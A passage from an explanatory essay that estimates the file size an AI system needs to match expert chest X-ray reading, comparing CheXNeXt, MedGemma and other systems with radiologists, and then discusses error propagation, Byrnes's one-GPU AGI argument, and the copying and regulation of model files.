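The estimate leaves out everything a trainee radiologist brings to the job, including eyesight, language and what they learned in medical school. Adding Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers, 10^9 bits, would take another 500 million parameters, or 500 MB at 8 bits each. That would raise the lowest figure in the table 15-fold but the highest by less than a third. The genome could add at most 6 × 10^9 bits of inherited information, or 3 GB at the same rates. The radiology would be negligible next to Byrnes's looser limit of 100 GB for everything an adult brain stores.

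However, the test requires only a small part of this general knowledge. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to recognize everyday photographs, then trained all its parameters on X-rays. The network has 6,968,206 parameters, so its general visual knowledge and its radiology knowledge together fit into 7 MB at 8 bits per parameter. It doesn't need to know language because it only outputs 14 probabilities.

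### Systems tested against radiologists

The complete system, CheXNeXt, averages the predictions of ten such networks. Its roughly 70 million parameters take up 279 MB at 32 bits each. At 8 bits each they would take up 70 MB, which would be enough if the rounding did not make the system less accurate. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random X-ray with a given finding as more suspicious than a random X-ray without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

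CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one finding and worse on three. On emphysema, a form of lung damage, it scored 0.704 and they scored 0.911. The other ten findings showed no statistically significant difference, though the test could have missed some real gaps. On fibrosis, or scarring, which was one of those ten, CheXNeXt scored 0.806 and the radiologists scored 0.897. CheXNeXt fails a criterion that requires expert accuracy on every finding, but it comes close enough to suggest that a system could meet the criterion without being enormous.

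An estimate based on the training labels is even smaller. The dataset has 112,120 X-rays with 14 yes/no labels each, so the labels contain at most 1.6 million bits, or 196 KB. Someone who already had the images, the starting network, the training program and its random seeds could use these labels to rebuild CheXNeXt exactly. The 196 KB is about a 46th of the information in the table's first row, but the two figures are compatible because radiologists learn much that this test doesn't cover.

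Later studies tested larger systems, with mixed results:

| System | Parameters | File at 8 bits | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNeXt | 70 million | 70 MB | nine radiologists, including three in training | better on 1 finding, no clear difference on 10, worse on 3 |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | 1 billion | 1 GB | reports by junior radiologists | most experts preferred its report in 30% of cases |
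| MedGemma-4B | 4 billion | 4 GB | three radiologists in training | 83.8%, against 77.3% for the best of them |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 GB | two qualified radiologists | less accurate than both |

*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the second row. Its system writes a report in one or two seconds on a laptop with a graphics card. In the main trial, junior radiologists who used it wrote slightly better reports in 18.5% less time. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reviews other studies in which AI made radiologists more accurate. Such results show that a system is useful, but an estimator needs to know how well the system performs alone.

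The MedGemma results appear to conflict. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that MedGemma beat the best of their human readers by about 13 questions out of 200. They describe this as AI exceeding expert human evaluation, but the readers were still in specialist training. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of MedGemma and seven other systems on 200 yes/no questions, half with the finding present. The systems scored between 50% and 73%, while the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

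Lotfinia and colleagues also show how a badly designed test can make an estimate far too small. One system with 7 billion parameters answered yes to every question, so it scored 100% on a set of 80 X-ray cases in which the finding was always present. Three radiologists scored between 59% and 81% on the same set. An estimate based on that test would put expert radiology skill at a few bytes, the size of a program that always answers yes.

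The required size can also rise steeply near the expert level. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, compared a system with three radiologists on five findings, using a correlation score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best single network scored 0.473 and the radiologists averaged 0.530. Averaging ten saved versions of the network raised its score to 0.523, which was not statistically significantly different from the radiologists' average. Reaching expert level took ten times the storage of a single network, at least with this method.

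A broader criterion is harder still to meet. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), readers had to name the diagnosis in 50 difficult cases. On the 13 that used ordinary X-rays, qualified radiologists scored 89% and trainees 53%. The radiologists beat GPT-5 and four other leading models on every type of scan. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the gap may have narrowed.

CheXNeXt and Janus-Pro-CXR fall within the estimated range of 36 MB to 1.8 GB, and MedGemma is somewhat above it. This is weak support for the estimate, because the range is wide and none of these systems clearly meets the criterion. It is better evidence against extreme claims, such as that this 14-finding test requires a terabyte, because a 70 MB system came close to meeting the criterion.

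### How the errors combine

The file size is a product of several uncertain factors. Multiplying the highest plausible value of each gives a range that is too wide, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for independent factors the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.)

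The table gives each spread as a standard deviation in powers of ten. A spread of 0.3 means that the true value is within a factor of 2 of the central value about two-thirds of the time, and a spread of 0.7 means that it is within a factor of 5 equally often. These spreads are judgments, since no one has measured them.

| Factor | Central value | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits retained per second | 10 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
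| Hours of learning | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Bits held per parameter | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Storage precision | 8 bits | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| File size | 180 MB | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The combined standard deviation is √0.76, or 0.87. For a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, which here is 1.43 powers of ten. Since 10^1.43 is about 27, the 90% range extends a factor of 27 either side of the centre, from about 7 MB to 4.9 GB.

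The retention rate accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance. Measuring it exactly would shrink the range to about 7-fold in either direction, while measuring one of the other factors exactly would shrink it only to 22-fold. Someone with limited time to improve the estimate should therefore work on the retention rate.

The rule fails when the factors depend on each other. Suppose the hospital's real test includes many rare diseases that the estimator overlooked. The system then needs more information than expected, and it may also hold fewer bits per parameter because rare diseases appear less often in the training data. Both errors make the estimate too small, so the true range is wider than the formula gives. In the worst case, all four errors always shift the estimate in the same direction, so the standard deviations themselves add up to 1.6 and the 90% range extends about 430-fold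 either way.

Dependence can also make errors cancel. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 makes it smaller, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments each parameter then held so much less that the same information needed a larger file. For dependent factors, the correct formula adds twice the covariance of each pair, which is positive when their errors move the total in the same direction and negative when they move it in opposite directions.

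No version of the formula covers a mistake in the method itself, such as Kurzweil's million bits per chess chunk.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Find the test, the required score, the permitted aids and the time allowed. Check that a trivial program, such as one that always answers yes, would fail.
2. Find out whether the number measures required information, storage capacity or file size.
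3. List what the estimate leaves out of the count, such as a base model, a pre-trained image network or a library of documents.
4. If the estimate starts from recorded data, see whether the total would change if someone recorded the same lessons in another format.
5. Look for the factor with the widest range, which is often the bits per second or per item, and see what evidence supports it.
6. Check that the bits held per parameter and the storage precision come from the same kind of model, trained on material that resembles the skill.
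7. Compare the result with the smallest complete system that passes the same test. The minimum can't be larger than that system.
8. See whether several factors could be wrong for the same reason.

### From stored bytes to one gaming computer

Forecasters are usually more interested in what a byte estimate implies than in the estimate itself. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes draws on his estimate of 10 GB for an adult brain to give a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had that time to make it efficient.

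His argument compares the brain with one graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090:

- **Calculation.** Byrnes thinks 10^14 operations per second is a very conservative upper limit for what the AI needs. The card can do 8.3 × 10^13, which is about the same.
- **Space.** The 10 GB of stored knowledge would fit into the 16 GB of memory that he assumes.
- **Reading speed.** The card can read 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could go through all 10 GB a hundred times per second.

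The second step is less certain than it looks because Byrnes's 10 GB figure can be read in two ways. He got it by scaling down the size of a compressed language model, so it may already be a file size. But he also describes it as 100 billion bits of incompressible information. If it measures information, then at 2 bits of information per 8-bit parameter the file would take up 50 GB and would not fit. His later limit of 100 GB doesn't fit under either reading.

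Byrnes says that the change to 100 GB barely affects his conclusion because he had left plenty of room for error. He also argues that people often need a hint to recall something they know, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment. A computer might then keep most of its knowledge on a slower disk and load what it needs. That seems possible, but it depends on the design of a program that no one has written.

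The speed at which the card reads its memory could also be a limit. A model that uses every parameter for each token could produce at most 100 tokens per second from a 10 GB file on this card. That is much faster than speech, but 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would take at least 100 seconds.

Cannell argues in the comments that the card reaches its full calculating speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers. A brain-like network with 10^14 synapses would have to read about 10^14 bytes per second, which would take 100 cards. In January 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 operations per second for an AI that matches humans, or about 3,600 such cards. Byrnes points out that an AI could meet this question's standard without matching von Neumann, and that a large and wasteful system might do so.

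This disagreement is mostly about how much calculation a program needs. The number of stored bytes can't settle it, because that number indicates only whether the program's knowledge fits into memory. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with far more hardware. For policy, though, the difference between one card and 100 may matter less than it seems, since a small company could afford 100.

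### Copying and regulation

File size is a weak barrier to copying a model once someone has access to it. At 100 megabits per second, the 1.8 GB radiologist model would take about two and a half minutes to download, and DeepSeek-R1, at 671 GB, would take only 15 hours. Size matters more for detecting theft, because a 1.8 GB transfer out of a company's network could pass for a film download, while a 671 GB transfer is easier to notice.

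The hardware needed to run a model is a stronger barrier. Byrnes cites a report that Nvidia had already sold 130,000 of these cards, apparently mostly to individuals. He argues that if one card were enough, the technology would be impossible to govern without something like totalitarian surveillance. He also expects the parameters of any such model to end up on the dark web eventually.

Others reply that large companies would have much stronger AI and could use it to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would, and points to the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which capable people and powerful institutions have failed to stop. He thinks the risk of something like an engineered pandemic depends on what the small system can do, even if a larger one can do more.

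This argument is strong for harms that one person could cause in private, but weaker for some other uses. A regulator can forbid hospitals to use an unapproved model for reading X-rays, however many copies exist, because hospitals are easy to inspect. When a company offers a model over the internet without releasing its file, the file's size matters only if someone steals it. A 26-byte update is hard to control only if the 15 GB model it modifies is freely available.

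### Training data, computation and dates

Forecasters can infer little about a model's training data from the size of the finished model. At one byte per pixel and the resolution the networks received, the X-rays used for CheXNeXt take up 29 GB, about 420 times as much as the 70 MB system. According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, the commercial system Lunit INSIGHT CXR was trained on 262,445 X-rays.

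Training computation is roughly the number of parameters times the number of training examples times a small constant. A model with a billion parameters therefore takes 750 times as much computation to train on 15 trillion tokens as on 20 billion, though the finished file is the same size.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates that a model with 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters would be enough to match anything a brain can do in one second. Training a model of that size would take 10^12 to 10^26 examples. The data range spans 14 powers of ten, compared with four for parameters, partly because some tasks give a learner frequent, detailed feedback and others rarely do. The estimate predates findings about how to balance model size and data, so its exact numbers are out of date.

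Learning a skill can also require a bigger network than storing it does. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes suggests that a learner needs spare capacity to track a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, and can discard the rest once it has found the good ones. He thinks this may explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

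Forecasters also can't infer from a small file size when AI will acquire a skill. CheXNeXt would have fitted on a 1990s hard disk, but Rajpurkar and colleagues write that the computing power and large datasets for such a system had only recently become available. Grandmaster-level chess in 4 KB came decades after computers had 4 KB of memory, because programmers first had to find the right program and wait for faster processors.

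The strongest reply is that human experts do learn from little data. An estimate based on 10,000 hours of study already assumes a learner that needs only 10,000 hours. Byrnes calculates that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as that engineer then uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites analyst Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio might be several hundred million. If someone found a learning method with the human ratio, and one gaming computer could run the result, training would take about 20 computer-years, which a small group could afford.

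CheXNeXt provides some support for this reply. Each of its two training stages took about 20 hours on a single graphics card. At 34 seconds per image, a radiologist could read the whole dataset in about 1,070 hours, far less than 10,000. So a narrow skill can fit in a small file and be trained with modest data and little computation. But CheXNeXt started from a network that had already learned general vision, and its labels came from reports that radiologists had written over many years.

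The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed. A forecaster who expects an early date therefore needs separate evidence about progress in learning methods. Byrnes thinks the training ratio may matter little for regulation, because even if only a few companies could train such a model from scratch, many people could obtain a leaked copy and adapt it cheaply. His argument applies only after the first such model exists, so it gives no reason to expect that model sooner.
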